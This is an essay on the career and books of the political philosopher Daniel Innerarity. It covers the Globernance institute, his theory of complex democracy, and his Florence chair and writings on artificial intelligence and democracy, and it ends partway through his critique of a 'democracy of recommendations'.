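# Daniel Innerarity: His Career, His Books and His Work on Artificial Intelligence and Democracy

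## Education, university posts and the founding of Globernance

Daniel Innerarity, born in Bilbao in 1959, is a political philosopher. He is a research professor at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU) with Ikerbasque, the Basque Foundation for Science, and he directs Globernance, an institute in San Sebastián for the study of democratic government. Since 2021 he has also held a chair on artificial intelligence and democracy at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, a postgraduate university founded by European states. He came to AI from political theory, through the older question of how a society can decide things together when nobody in it can see the whole. *Reseña de Innerarity,D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (Urteaga, 2026) reports that, for him, the basic problem of AI is that people hand over more and more of their decisions to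 it. This problem involves two old concerns of political philosophy, who decides and who answers for the decision.

### Navarra and the book on Habermas

Innerarity took his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Navarra, a private Catholic university in Pamplona, according to *Daniel Innerarity*, a profile on the site of the Real Instituto Elcano, a Madrid think tank. Neither that profile nor his own *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity* gives the year or subject of the thesis. The Elcano profile credits him with forty-two years of teaching and research and mentions a 2022 prize, which puts the start of his career in the first half of the 1980s. *Relación de autores*, an undated list of contributors to one of Navarra's journals, has him teaching the history of political thought at the university, a post the short biographies omit. Without that post, his articles of the early 1990s, on Nietzsche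 and postmodernity, might suggest that he came to politics late.

His early book *Praxis e intersubjetividad. La teoría crítica de Jürgen Habermas* had appeared by the mid-1980s. Martínez (1986) reviewed it in a Spanish journal of the history of philosophy, and the catalogue entry for the review lists both 1984 and 1986 as dates. The book may be a reworked doctoral thesis, but that is a guess based on the timing.

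The "critical theory" of the subtitle is a tradition that began with the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers and social scientists around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. Critical theorists ask what social conditions and power relations lie behind forms of reasoning that a society accepts as neutral. For example, they would ask who chose what counts as a cost in a cost-benefit calculation that looks like plain arithmetic.

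The difficulty with this way of working is that if power shapes every standard of reason, it also shapes the critic's own, and the criticism then has no basis. Jürgen Habermas, born in 1929 and the best-known philosopher of the school's second generation, looked for a solution in language. Horkheimer and Adorno had mostly pictured reason as a single subject knowing, handling and mastering an object. Habermas began instead with two people trying to reach an understanding. Anyone who asserts something to another person implicitly claims that it is true, and the other person can ask for reasons. That relation between speakers is the "intersubjectivity" of Innerarity's title, and "praxis" is the everyday activity in which people make such claims and test them.

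Habermas drew from this a test for laws and institutions. A norm is legitimate if the people it affects could agree to it in a discussion among equals, where the only pressure allowed is that of the better argument. Habermas called this "coercion without coercion", a phrase that La Torre (2026) puts at the centre of his legal theory. About forty years after the Habermas book, Innerarity took up the same tradition in the title of his book on AI, *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025).

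### Munich, Nietzsche and postmodernity

Innerarity began a research fellowship in Munich on 1 January 1988, according to the Humboldt Foundation, which pays for foreign scholars to work in Germany. The foundation lists his host as Robert Spaemann, of the philosophy institute at Ludwig Maximilian University. Spaemann, a Catholic philosopher, had attacked Habermas's ideal of a society free of domination as a utopia, which made him an interesting choice for a student of Habermas.

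*Daniel Innerarity*, a profile by the Portuguese foundation FFMS, places the fellowship at the Sorbonne in Paris rather than in Munich. The funder's own record should take precedence, and the European University Institute's biography also gives Munich. That biography mentions a visiting professorship at the Sorbonne directly after the fellowship, so the Portuguese profile probably conflates the two. Innerarity also studied in Switzerland and Italy, but the biographies don't give the universities or years.

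Two articles in *Anuario Filosófico*, a philosophy journal of the University of Navarra, indicate what Innerarity was thinking about after Munich. *La filosofía como tragedia* (Innerarity, 1992) presents Nietzsche as a man with an extraordinary appetite for truth who exposed one comfortable illusion after another and finally declared that there is nothing but illusion. Innerarity objects that detecting a lie requires some idea of truth, just as a false coin presupposes gold. Anyone who concludes that everything is false has given up the idea that let him detect falsehood, so Nietzsche cannot justify his own indignation at it. This is close to the difficulty that Habermas had found in the older Frankfurt School. Innerarity deals with it by accepting Nietzsche's criticism of the limited and self-interested ways in which people get hold of the truth, but not his criticism of truth itself.

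In *Tras la postmodernidad*, Innerarity (1994) moves from studying one thinker to studying a whole epoch, modernity, which he defines as the construction of a distinction between an observing subject and the objects it observes. Copernicus had removed humanity from the centre of things, and people compensated by constructing a fixed viewpoint for themselves. Innerarity's best illustration is central perspective in painting, which arranges the whole scene for one motionless spectator who never appears in it.

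Postmodern thinkers then challenged the idea of that spectator and pointed to the interests and prejudices behind every claim to objectivity. But in Innerarity's view they kept Kant's assumption that only what is independent of the subject can be objective, and so they still divided the subjective from the objective in the same way. He thinks subjectivism is just as modern as objectivism, because the need to choose between them is what makes both modern. He wanted a kind of thinking that could accept ambiguity and still form general views of a fragmented whole.

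The article relies heavily on metaphor and offers little method. It presents the noisy, up-to-the-minute sparrow as a better emblem for philosophy than Hegel's owl, which always arrives too late. Still, Innerarity describes people after Copernicus who can't control the chain of reactions around them or grasp the process as a whole, and his later theory of "complex democracy" starts from much the same predicament.

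### Zaragoza, Ikerbasque and the visiting posts

By 2007 he was at the University of Zaragoza. The Basque government's page on him, Euskadi.eus' *Daniel Innerarity*, then listed him as *profesor titular* of philosophy there, the lower of the two tenured ranks in Spanish public universities, below *catedrático* (full professor). His own biography omits Zaragoza, as does his present employer's profile, Ikerbasque's *Daniel Innerarity*.

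Ikerbasque gives no date for his appointment either. The 2007 listing still has him at Zaragoza, while Globernance's *Report 2010 • 2011 • 2012*, from about the beginning of 2013, lists him as a professor at UPV/EHU and an Ikerbasque researcher. He moved between those dates, probably before 2010, when he founded the institute with a professor from UPV/EHU.

The full professorship is harder to date because the sources disagree about his position. His own biography describes him as *catedrático* of political and social philosophy, as do Université de Strasbourg's *Perfil Daniel Innerarity*, written in 2011 or later, and *Ojalá el mundo intelectual colabore más con la política* (Aguirre Sorondo, 2015), an interview with a short biography attached. The Humboldt Foundation also lists him as a full professor. Ikerbasque calls him an Ikerbasque Research Professor and mentions no university chair.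 Most likely, *catedrático* is a loose rendering of a senior research post, though he may also have won a chair in the strict sense after 2007. Only an official notice of appointment would settle the question.

An ordinary chair is a university post, normally held by a civil servant who has won a public competition, has a required teaching load and helps run the department. Ikerbasque, by contrast, is a public foundation that recruits and funds researchers, who work at a Basque university or research centre. Their main duty is research, and their host department need not match their discipline. Innerarity, a philosopher, is based in the Constitutional Law Department of the Law Faculty.

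Such a post also allows long absences, and he has had many. The Basque government's 2007 listing already included visiting professorships at the Sorbonne and at the institute of political studies of Bordeaux IV. Around 2012 he was at the EUI's Robert Schuman Centre for Advanced Studies, roughly a decade before he took up the chair in Florence. FFMS dates his visiting professorship at the London School of Economics (LSE) to 2014, and by the spring of 2015 he was an associate director of studies at the Fondation Maison des Sciences de l'Homme in Paris. Real Instituto Elcano also lists, without dates, the Davis Chair at Georgetown University in Washington and a visiting professorship at the Max Planck Institute for public law in Heidelberg.

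### How Globernance works

In 2015 Aguirre Sorondo asked Innerarity what citizens could do in a world governed by markets. Innerarity replied that the main task was to strengthen politics, which had occupied him for years. He said that people since the Enlightenment have worked to limit political power because it was too strong. Those limits are still necessary, in his view, but politics is now too weak, because financial markets override governments and governments have to keep pace with the media. He wanted more academics to help, provided they accept that politics has its own logic and that a professor cannot go into parliament and give a class. Globernance, then five years old, was his own way of helping from outside politics.

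Innerarity founded Globernance with Juan José Álvarez, a professor of private international law at UPV/EHU. The group of researchers around the two men came together in January 2010 and established the institute that September, with Innerarity as director and Álvarez as secretary. Its full name is Instituto de Gobernanza Democrática. "Governance" here means steering through cooperation among interdependent governments, companies and social groups, rather than command from the top. Cabello writes in *Globernance, the Prestigious Basque Institute for Democratic Governance* that the institute is legally a European association with foreign academics among its partners. It also belongs to the Basque network of science, technology and innovation.

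Public institutions and private companies fund the institute, though its first report does not give the amounts. By the time of that report, the institute had signed agreements with the university, the city council of San Sebastián, Ikerbasque, the telecommunications company Euskaltel and Paidós, the publisher of two of Innerarity's books. Basque public bodies are also its customers. In 2012 it trained staff of the Provincial Council of Bizkaia in citizen participation and wrote a diagnostic report for the council on how to encourage it. The institute needs the goodwill of the governments it advises, so outside assessments of its work would be useful. Cabello credits it with "unquestionable prestige", but as its technical secretary he is not an independent source.

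The institute is based in the Aiete palace under an agreement with the city. The palace was a residence of the Spanish royal family in the nineteenth century and the summer residence of the dictator Francisco Franco from 1940 to 1975. The city later turned it into a House of Peace and Human Rights, where Globernance works alongside the municipal human rights department. In its first years the institute had about ten researchers and assistants working in seven areas, from local and European governance to energy, human rights and technology. Its advisory council included the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Alain Touraine, who both came to the Basque Country to lecture, and the philosopher Gianni Vattimo.

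Globernance usually held a conference and then published the papers as a book. In October 2010 Innerarity directed a seminar on global risks such as climate change, food and health problems and financial crisis. The fourteen speakers included Javier Solana, the former head of European Union foreign policy, who edited the papers with Innerarity in a volume published the following July. In December 2011 the institute and the Basque Parliament held a conference in Vitoria on the internet and the future of democracy, directed by the French philosopher Serge Champeau. The speakers discussed whether digital media extend the public sphere or fragment it, and how the relation between citizens, experts and politicians changes. Champeau and Innerarity published the papers in 2012. Innerarity was therefore addressing digital technology nearly ten years before the Florence chair, at first as a question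 about media and public debate.

The largest event of 2013 was a conference in Bilbao on 2 and 3 September, "Europe After the Euro Crisis: Legitimacy, Democracy and Justice". Globernance lists among the speakers Josep Borrell, a former president of the European Parliament, the legal scholar Christian Joerges and the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaidis. The subject was contentious at the time because the rescue of the euro had moved major decisions about national budgets away from national parliaments. In 2014, Innerarity, Champeau and others edited a collection in English with almost the same title.

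That year the institute was also developing a scorecard with Eudel, the association of Basque municipalities, to improve the ethical conduct of town councils. It reported to the Basque government on whether Basque teams could legally compete in international sporting events. It later coordinated twelve European universities in Human Rights in Business, a European Commission project.

Since 2013 the institute's main public event has been an annual congress, the Bilbao European Encounters. Globernance has posted recordings of the 2023 and 2024 congresses and of two long sessions on governing the future of Europe. The 2024 congress, the eleventh, dealt with education in digital environments. The institute's online calendar for June 2025 was empty. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the 2023 congress took place in November, but there is little sign of the crowded programme of the early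 years. In January 2026 Urteaga still named Innerarity as director.

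## Main books on democracy, knowledge and complexity

Innerarity had been writing about politics for about ten years when he founded Globernance in 2010. In the preface to *Una teoría de la democracia compleja* ("A Theory of Complex Democracy"), Innerarity (2020) traces this work back to around 2000, when he came to think that politics in its existing form was completely inadequate for governing the contemporary world. He presents several of his later books as parts of one project on the complexity of time, space and knowledge, but warns that he only imposed this order afterwards. The grouping is still useful because the books overlap heavily.

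### From hospitality to government

Innerarity was still writing general philosophy in *Ética de la hospitalidad* (2001), which Routledge published in English as *Ethics of Hospitality* in 2017. He uses hospitality as a model for ethics as a whole. A host has to deal with guests who surprise him and whom he does not control. Innerarity thinks much of life is like that, and that people live well if they can receive what is strange or unexpected.

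*La transformación de la política* (2002) turns to government, which faces a similar limit. A modern state cannot simply command the society around it, so politicians have to bargain with people and organisations they do not control. Innerarity puts this book first in his list of works leading to complex democracy. *Rethinking the Future of Politics* (2010), listed among the English editions in *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity*, is probably a translation of it.

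### Societies that are hard to observe and neglect their future

In *La sociedad invisible* (2004), Innerarity argues that people cannot directly observe much of what shapes their lives, such as financial flows, networks and technological risks, so they have to interpret indirect signs. He had an early experience of this with the Chernobyl accident of 1986. In an interview with Garcés (2022), he recalled being in Bavaria, 1,700 kilometres from the reactor, when the authorities told people not to eat fruit and vegetables. His Humboldt fellowship in Munich began in 1988, so this was presumably an earlier stay.

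*El futuro y sus enemigos* (2009) is about time. Its central idea, as Williston (2014) explains in a review of the English edition, *The Future and Its Enemies* (2012), is "false mobility". Technology, social relations and daily life all speed up, yet democratic societies produce little that is new, because people mostly want more of what they have, and sooner. Governments hurry from one deadline to the next and leave the burdens to people who cannot vote yet. Innerarity calls for a new social contract that includes duties to future generations. He also defends a "post-heroic" politics of gradual change, and even welcomes some boredom in public life as a sign that politics has not absorbed everything else.

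Innerarity sees enemies of the future on both the right and the left. The right accepts technological and economic change uncritically, while the left retreats into utopian criticism and leaves its opponents to run things. Williston finds the book short on examples and adds his own, climate change, with its endless conferences and reports and lack of action. He concludes that politics must first free itself from ideology, but Innerarity (2025) later argues in *Democracy and Complexity* that ideological choices remain necessary no matter how much evidence or discussion there is.

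### Knowledge and the limits of the nation state

Innerarity (2011) took up the third kind of complexity in *La democracia del conocimiento*, which Bloomsbury published as *The Democracy of Knowledge* in 2013. He treats knowledge more as a means of living together than as a reflection of objective truth, so he holds that scientific questions concern all citizens and that a democracy should bring expert findings into public discussion. He also thinks people wrongly blame their main collective problems on a lack of will, when the deeper failure is one of knowledge.

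His later account of the 2008 financial crisis illustrates this. Regulators watched the risks of individual institutions, but each institution protected itself with financial products that tied it to others, so trouble in one could spread to many. A regulator could have known a great deal about every bank and still missed the danger, because it came from the connections between banks. For the same reason, Innerarity rejects the claim that households caused the crisis by living beyond their means.

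Climate change fits the argument less well. Innerarity told Garcés in 2022 that the trouble with present democracies is not ignorance of what to do, and that the way societies organise themselves makes them slow to change. Scientists broadly agree on the direction, but the measures disrupt habits of consumption and transport and bring up old injustices between countries. This weakens the general claim of 2011, unless "knowledge" includes the ability to organise.

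*Un mundo de todos y de nadie* (2013), published in English as *Governance in the New Global Disorder* (2016), deals with space, specifically threats that cross borders and that no sovereign state can manage alone. *La democracia en Europa* (2017; English edition 2018) applies this idea to the European Union. In an essay for IDEES, a Catalan journal, Innerarity argues that the Union is a complex democracy of its own kind and that models taken from the nation state do not fit it.

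Two other books of the period deal with dissatisfied citizens. *La política en tiempos de indignación* (2015; in English 2018) grew out of the years of street protest, when Innerarity was worried about enthusiasm for direct democracy. Innerarity (2014) had argued in *Democracia sin política* that representation and mediation between citizens and decisions were missing. In *Política para perplejos* (2018) he criticises referendums because, according to Jaime-Jiménez's (2019) review, he thinks they give people power for a moment and then leave their rulers to manage everything that follows. Innerarity prefers a political system so well balanced that almost anyone could govern within it.

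### The theory of complex democracy

Innerarity sets out his position most fully in *Una teoría de la democracia compleja*. In his own biography, he dates the book to 2019 and its English translation, *A Theory of Complex Democracy*, to 2024, but their title pages give January 2020 and 2025. The translation is the last of the ten English titles on his list, two of which are edited collections. The list omits *La sociedad invisible*, *Política para perplejos* and everything he wrote after *Una teoría de la democracia compleja*.

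Innerarity opens by claiming that simplicity threatens democracy more than violence, corruption or inefficiency do. Part of the problem is that concepts such as sovereignty, representation and legitimacy come from smaller, slower and more uniform societies. He quotes Rousseau, who advised Poland in 1772 that small states prosper because their rulers can see for themselves the harm that people do and the good that rulers themselves must do. John Stuart Mill similarly treated social effects as the sum of individual ones.

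Innerarity replies that this sum works only for systems that are complicated, not complex. A clock is complicated, but someone who understands every part can work out what the whole will do. In a complex system, the interactions produce effects that no part produces alone, and a small disturbance can grow into a very large one. Nobody can list all its elements and connections.

Politicians also have an incentive to simplify, since one who names a single culprit or divides the country into "us" and "them" has an advantage over one who talks about limits and shared responsibility. Innerarity thinks this has split politics into technocracy, which focuses on what works, and populism, which appeals to what people want. He expects both to fail, populism because a government that ignores complexity will be ineffective, and technocracy because one that follows only technical criteria will lose its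 legitimacy.

His solution borrows from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Under W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator that faces more kinds of disturbance needs more kinds of response to keep the results under control. For example, if a regulator has three responses to twelve disturbances, and no response gives the same result for two different disturbances, it can reduce the twelve possible results to four at best (12 ÷ 3). Innerarity concludes that a complex society needs institutions complex enough to match it.

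This is an analogy, since nobody has counted the responses available to a parliament. The law also does not settle who should govern, and a large bureaucracy might have more responses than an elected assembly. Innerarity therefore needs a separate argument for democracy, and he bases it on how democracies collect information and correct mistakes. He cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who thought that the British Parliament once held more intelligence than any other institution in Europe because of the reports it received. In the interview with Garcés, he added a point from Spinoza that it is harder to persist in an error when an opposition can criticise and terms of office are limited.

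Innerarity defines a complex democracy as one that balances all its elements, including elections, participation, expert judgement, the rule of law, independent authorities and the protection of minorities. A simplified democracy puts one of them above the rest, whether the immediate will of the people, the experts' promise of results or the stability of the legal order.

### The remedies and their gaps

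Arenas-Arias (2020) describes Innerarity's remedies in a review of the Spanish edition. Innerarity wants to spread power over several centres, with the European Union as his main example, and prefers negotiated decisions to simple majority rule. He wants institutions that reward long-term decisions, improve forecasting and protect future interests. He considers present electorates incomplete because they leave out people and interests that the decisions affect. His reforms would give more weight to future generations, women and the environment.

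Citizens have to be able to follow all this, which was already the theme of his short book *Comprender la democracia* (2018). In Innerarity's view, they need to understand the logic of politics, for example why parties that negotiate have to give something up, but they don't have to master pension finance or climate negotiations.

The most questionable remedy is "indirect government", in which public authorities use less force and mostly encourage people to do what serves the common good. Someone has to decide what the common good is, and in his 2025 article Innerarity adopts the German sociologist Renate Mayntz's view that there is no objective criterion for deciding this for a whole society. The encouragement therefore rests on a disputed political choice, and it may be less noticeable than a law. Innerarity does require decisions to be intelligible enough for citizens to oversee them,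 which is a partial safeguard.

Several reviewers say Innerarity diagnoses problems more than he proposes solutions. Jaime-Jiménez found few concrete answers in *Política para perplejos*, though he valued its new perspectives, and Williston thought *The Future and Its Enemies* raised more questions than it answered. In a hostile review of *Una teoría de la democracia compleja*, Segovia (2021) called the book an altar of commonplaces and thanked God that it had no conclusions, but he admitted that he only skimmed it after the second chapter. The complaint is more convincing from Jaime-Jiménez and Williston, who were sympathetic.

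Innerarity replies that his theory is a first step in exploring a labyrinth and cannot solve every problem, and that governments without an adequate theory will make practical mistakes. In 2025 he added that nobody can specify the ends of politics in advance, because they develop as a society changes. This is a fair reason not to draw up a complete blueprint, but his theory places so much value on learning that he should also welcome trials. Arenas-Arias's account of the book contains no design that settles, for example, who would speak for future generations, how they would get the post, or whether they could block a majority. Globernance's scorecard for town councils is closer to a prescription than most of the remedies in the book.

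Segovia also makes a sharper objection: he suspects that "complexity" is itself a simplification, a single mental scheme used to explain everything. Innerarity can answer that his definition excludes systems that are merely complicated, and that under his theory no one can see the whole. Still, he applies the term to banks, brains, epidemics and parliaments. He says he does not mean to contradict Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who recommends simpler government, but he gives no test for deciding when an institution needs more complexity or less. Without one, he could blame almost any political failure on too little complexity.

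### The pandemic as a worked example

*Pandemocracia* (2020) applies the theory to COVID-19. Innerarity begins by asking who is responsible. In an email interview about the book with Escobar (2021), he explained that complex crises come from many errors that overlap or follow one another, so it is a mistake to look for one incompetent or wicked actor. Many actors still share responsibility, and the response has to be cooperative too.

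The next step is to find the right level for each task. Innerarity thought research and public health institutions needed more global coordination, while supplies and aid might work better if managed more locally. He also thought Europe had learned something since the financial crisis, because its recovery funds involved a degree of shared debt that had been unthinkable ten years earlier.

Governments then had to decide what to do with expert advice. A group of Spanish scientists published a manifesto telling politicians that they had the power but the scientists had the knowledge. Innerarity objected that this overstated both the politicians' power and the scientists' knowledge. He returned to the manifesto in a lecture in Finland, *Valta ja tieto tietämättömyyden yhteiskunnassa* ("Power and Knowledge in the Society of Ignorance"), pointing out that epidemiologists probably recommended more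 extensive closures than economists or education researchers would have (Innerarity, 2024). Epidemiology cannot determine how much lost schooling is acceptable for a given reduction in infections, so someone has to weigh the two and answer to the public for the result.

Vaccines show why he expects cooperation to come more from clear thinking than from generosity. Nobody is safe from a contagious virus while it circulates elsewhere, so a rich country that helps a poor one also protects itself. Speaking to Garcés, he wondered whether one dose fewer in rich countries and one more in poor ones might have prevented the omicron variant. This is speculation that only epidemiological evidence could settle. Much of this advice does not require a theory of complexity, but the theory adds a reason not to give the whole decision to any one body, whether a ministry or a committee of virologists.

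### Deciding under ignorance

In *La sociedad del desconocimiento* ("The Society of Ignorance"), Innerarity (2022) asks why science is so widely recognized and so widely distrusted at the same time. He looks for the cause in how modern societies produce knowledge rather than in old-fashioned irrationality. Everyone depends on a long chain of scientists, journalists and politicians, nobody can check every link, and some people choose badly whom to trust.

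More research will not remove the difficulty of deciding under ignorance. If a government knows the possible harms of a new technology and their probabilities, it can calculate the expected loss. Under ignorance, it lacks a complete list of the harms and cannot tell whether the missing ones matter, but it still has to choose between going ahead and taking precautions. Innerarity regards this as a political choice, because no scientific finding can determine how much ignorance a society should accept.

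This is also his reply to the objection that stressing complexity favours experts over voters. Arenas-Arias recalls the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio's point that as the state began to regulate the economy, more questions needed technicians and became too hard for the average citizen to follow. A theory that makes society look even more complex seems to help the technicians. Innerarity answers that experts are ignorant too and disagree with one another. He wants to integrate their advice into wider procedures of government. In the Finnish lecture he criticises "epistemocracy", the belief that better knowledge can settle political conflicts, because people who agree on all the facts may still have different values and interests.

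Innerarity's reply succeeds as an argument against handing decisions over to experts, but it does less to address accountability. Each additional authority, negotiation or level of government makes it harder for voters to see who decided what, and his remedies add more of them. He relies on making politics intelligible but does not show that citizens can follow it. His distrust of referendums also leaves voters with one fewer way to overrule specialists.

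His view of the pandemic's effect on public trust has shifted. In 2021 he told Escobar that populism had weakened because the crisis had restored respect for expert knowledge, though he warned that social anger might revive it. By 2024 he was describing conspiracy theories as partly a reaction to policies that followed epidemiology and virology without question. When politicians claim that science leaves no alternative, he argues, some people look for alternative facts. He recommends reopening the debate over political choices instead of endlessly repeating the facts. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no data for it. Comparing countries whose governments relied on epidemiologists to different degrees would be a reasonable test.

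### Freedom in a plural society

The pandemic also led Innerarity to write about freedom. *La libertad democrática* (2023) collects newspaper articles, mostly from 2020 to 2022. He noticed that the Spanish right, traditionally the defender of order, was calling for disobedience, while the left tended to follow the health authorities. Bernete (2024), in a review of the book, explains that the right understood freedom as the absence of restrictions on the individual. Innerarity thinks this overlooks the social conditions that make people free and the effects of one person's actions on others. He calls freedom "democratic" when it is compatible with living together in a plural society.

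One of his examples is the parental veto, which lets parents keep their children out of school activities they object to. Its defenders appeal to the freedom of the family, while Innerarity thinks the veto puts parental authority above the pluralism that children can meet at school. They could answer that differences between families are also part of pluralism. The definition alone does not determine how far the school may go, nor does it give the state unlimited power. Innerarity treats prohibition as a last resort, even against a far right that he thinks defines itself by excluding people who think differently.

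Bernete describes Innerarity as a writer who makes proposals, but the ones Bernete mentions concern political culture and citizens' involvement more than new institutions. The book's defence of universal suffrage is more definite. Innerarity argues that people have the right to vote because decisions affect them, whatever their competence, and that nobody is entitled to judge who votes well. This is a stronger answer to defenders of expert rule than the argument from ignorance, because it would hold even if experts were right more often than voters.

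## The Florence chair and his work on artificial intelligence

Innerarity took up the chair on AI and democracy at the European University Institute's Florence School of Transnational Governance in 2021. He holds it as a part-time professor. According to the institute, its funding comes from Spain's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation and from NextGenerationEU, the European Union's pandemic recovery fund. The institute lists no technology company among the funders.

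The Basque broadcaster EITB calls the Florence chair the first of its kind in the world. The university does not say this in its own description of the chair, and confirming it would take a worldwide survey of university posts.

The chair's stated aim is to develop a political philosophy of AI, which Innerarity thinks neither engineers nor people who write ethical codes can supply. In the chair's programme, he describes enthusiasts who hope that technology will replace a failing politics and pessimists who fear that it will. He thinks both are wrong to believe that it can. Several sentences of the programme reappear almost word for word in the introduction to his 2025 book, so the chair and the book are best read as one project.

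### What the chair has done

According to the European University Institute's *Activities & Events*, the chair launched REDemocracIA, an Ibero-American network on democracy and AI, on 4 October 2022. The network's second seminar, that December, dealt with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. In January 2023 Helga Nowotny, an Austrian sociologist of science and a senior fellow of the chair, gave the chair's first lecture, "Will Democracy Survive Artificial Intelligence".

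The chair also held policy dialogues in Florence in May 2023 and May 2024. IE University's *Policy Dialogue on AI & Democracy* (2024) records that the philosopher Ted Lechterman spoke at the second about the different things people mean when they call for AI to be "democratized" and the puzzles that result. Some want more people to have access to the technology, for example, while others want the public to control the companies that make it.

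The university gives the programme's period as 2021–2025, so its present status is unclear. Urteaga still named Innerarity as holder of the chair in January 2026. He also has the title on the European University Institute's undated staff page and in an undated interview about his 2025 book by the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), an online university in Barcelona. He seems to have kept the title, but none of these sources mentions new funding, and the original grant may have run out.

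### Why he thinks AI cannot take over politics

Innerarity makes his central argument in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, a five-page article that he submitted to *AI & Society* in July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The journal published it online in February 2023 and then in a 2024 volume, so the EUI's catalogue cites it as Innerarity (2024). Innerarity (2023) responds to people who think that algorithms will be able to govern once they have better data and more computing power. He thinks neither would help, because political questions are not the kind that data and computing power can settle.

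He begins by arguing that algorithms decide well where the relation between input and output is clear, as in a decision tree made of "if… then" rules. They need categories that a computer can process, so even an estimate of probability ends up as a yes or a no. Putting a situation into such categories leaves out some of its context. People are better at context and can manage with little information. His example is a child who can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures, while a machine needs an enormous number.

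Innerarity argues that politics mostly deals with ambiguous problems. An administrator has a goal and looks for the best way to reach it, but in politics people also disagree about the goal and about what the problem is. Suppose a city uses a model to predict how a congestion charge would change traffic. The prediction may be accurate, but residents can still disagree about whether the main problem is traffic, dirty air or the cost of getting to work from the suburbs. Innerarity connects this with the "frame problem", the classic difficulty in AI of getting a system to identify which facts are relevant to a situation its designers did not foresee.

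Political decisions are also contingent, meaning that they could reasonably have gone another way. Even after people have consulted every expert and analysed all the data, it may not be clear what to do. Innerarity holds that the properly political decision starts at this point. More information may improve the decision, but someone still has to make it. This is why he thinks democracy exists *because* people don't know enough. As in his theory of complex democracy, criticism and opposition protect a society against error, and a society that suppressed them for the sake of exactness would lose that protection.

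Innerarity also argues that even if algorithms could handle the whole process, a democracy could not establish that their decisions were correct without appealing to the free political will of its citizens. He thinks democracies often decide better than other systems, but that their legitimacy comes from popular authorisation rather than from their results.

The article's title overstates its argument. Innerarity concedes that a society could hand its politics over to AI. He uses "epistemically impossible" to mean that it could not do so because AI was better at the job, and that the result would be bad decisions on the central questions. This prediction about the quality of decisions depends partly on what machines can do.

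His description of machines is the weakest part of the argument. "If… then" rules describe older software much better than large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, use the context a person gives them, and can answer a vague question with a qualified paragraph. In his 2025 book, Innerarity acknowledges that learning systems adapt rather than follow rules written in advance. But the headings of the book's last chapter closely match the article's, and Urteaga quotes from it the same claim that there are things AI cannot do because it is not capable of them. The points about disputed goals and popular authorisation are much stronger, since they do not depend on any particular technology.

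### The UNESCO paper

UNESCO then commissioned Innerarity to assess the effects of AI on democracy. The resulting paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (Innerarity, 2024), is more practical than the article, and he is much more worried in it. In the article he had asked whether AI could replace political judgement. In the paper he also asks how AI affects the conditions under which citizens form their judgements.

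He argues that much of the harm comes from the ordinary design of digital platforms and does not require a plot. Their algorithms favour content that matches what users already think, which separates users from people who disagree with them. Campaigns can use psychological profiles to send each voter a different message, so opponents may never see a claim they would want to answer. He also divides people into those who generate data, those who can store it and those who know how to exploit it. The last group is the smallest and has the most power.

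He proposes sorting political tasks by what each requires. AI can help officials assess policies and understand social preferences, especially where data are plentiful, but it cannot set the goals. He warns that relying on AI for political decisions could lead to an automated democracy in which people have less control. He also warns that people may believe they are deciding when they are only following a pattern that a system has laid out.

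The recommendations include audits of algorithms, a way for people to contest automated decisions, labels on AI-generated products, and parliamentary committees that look ahead so that laws don't go out of date too soon. He wants oversight to begin before a system causes harm, because large companies can easily pay fines and the damage is often hard to undo. These proposals are more concrete than most of his remedies for complex democracy, but many governments could sign parts of the paper without changing much. He doesn't say, for instance, which body could block a system or on what grounds. He is also inconsistent about fact-checking, calling its effect limited in one chapter and proven in another.

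### A critical theory of algorithms

*Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025) is Innerarity's fullest treatment of the subject. The publisher, Galaxia Gutenberg, dates the first edition to March 2025. Innerarity wrote most of the book while he held the chair and finished it in Adorno's former office at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the home of the Frankfurt School.

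Innerarity begins by noting that states counted and classified people long before they had computers, and that Hobbes already described the state as an artificial man. Following the historian Jon Agar, he traces the origins of the computer to public administration, so he doesn't regard calculation as foreign to politics. He thinks the change is that people now use machines to make some decisions as well as to carry them out, and that the outcome is not fully predictable. A democracy needs a chain of responsibility that leads from each decision back to the voters, and a system that changes as it learns makes that chain harder to follow.

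Innerarity considers three responses to this. One is to pause development. A group of scientists and technology executives asked for a six-month pause in a 2023 open letter. Innerarity objects that governments could not enforce it, that it would favour companies that already had large models, and that work might continue in secret. He also asks how a threat can be so grave if six months are enough to neutralise it. This is a little unfair, because the signatories wanted the time to agree on safety rules and did not promise that the danger would then be over. The point about enforcement is stronger. He notes that the European Union's AI Act took four years to pass, with another two for countries to apply it.

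Another response is to write codes of ethics, which he thinks restrain too little. In his example, a search engine that is transparent and does not discriminate could satisfy an ethical code even though a single private company would still control much of the public's access to information. Ethics in this sense is about how people use a technology, but he also wants to examine the power that comes with it. In the UNESCO paper, however, he praised a code adopted by the Basque province of Gipuzkoa.

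Innerarity chooses the remaining option, political criticism. Older critical theorists tried to expose ideologies that hid the interests of the powerful. Innerarity thinks the ideology of the digital age consists less of deliberate concealment than of thoughtlessness, in which people stop asking what kind of reasoning an algorithm uses and whether there are alternatives. The critic's job is to show, in Horkheimer's phrase, that things need not be this way. Some companies, however, do conceal how their systems work for commercial reasons. Innerarity recognizes this, since he includes intentional opacity among the types he distinguishes in the book, but his definition of the ideology plays it down.

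### The democracy of recommendations

The book's most distinctive criticism is of what Innerarity calls a "democracy of recommendations". Online shops such as Amazon infer what customers want from what they have looked at and bought. A government could similarly use people's digital traces to infer which policies they "really" want, without parties, campaigns or perhaps even elections. This sounds democratic because the system makes suggestions and is meant to satisfy people's preferences.

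Innerarity first objects that people's behavior as consumers is poor evidence of what they want as citizens. Someone who drives to work every day may still vote for a tram line because she wants to live in a city where she doesn't have to drive, but her location data would show only the driving. Asked about this in the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he replied that what people want depends on what they say they want, not on what others infer.

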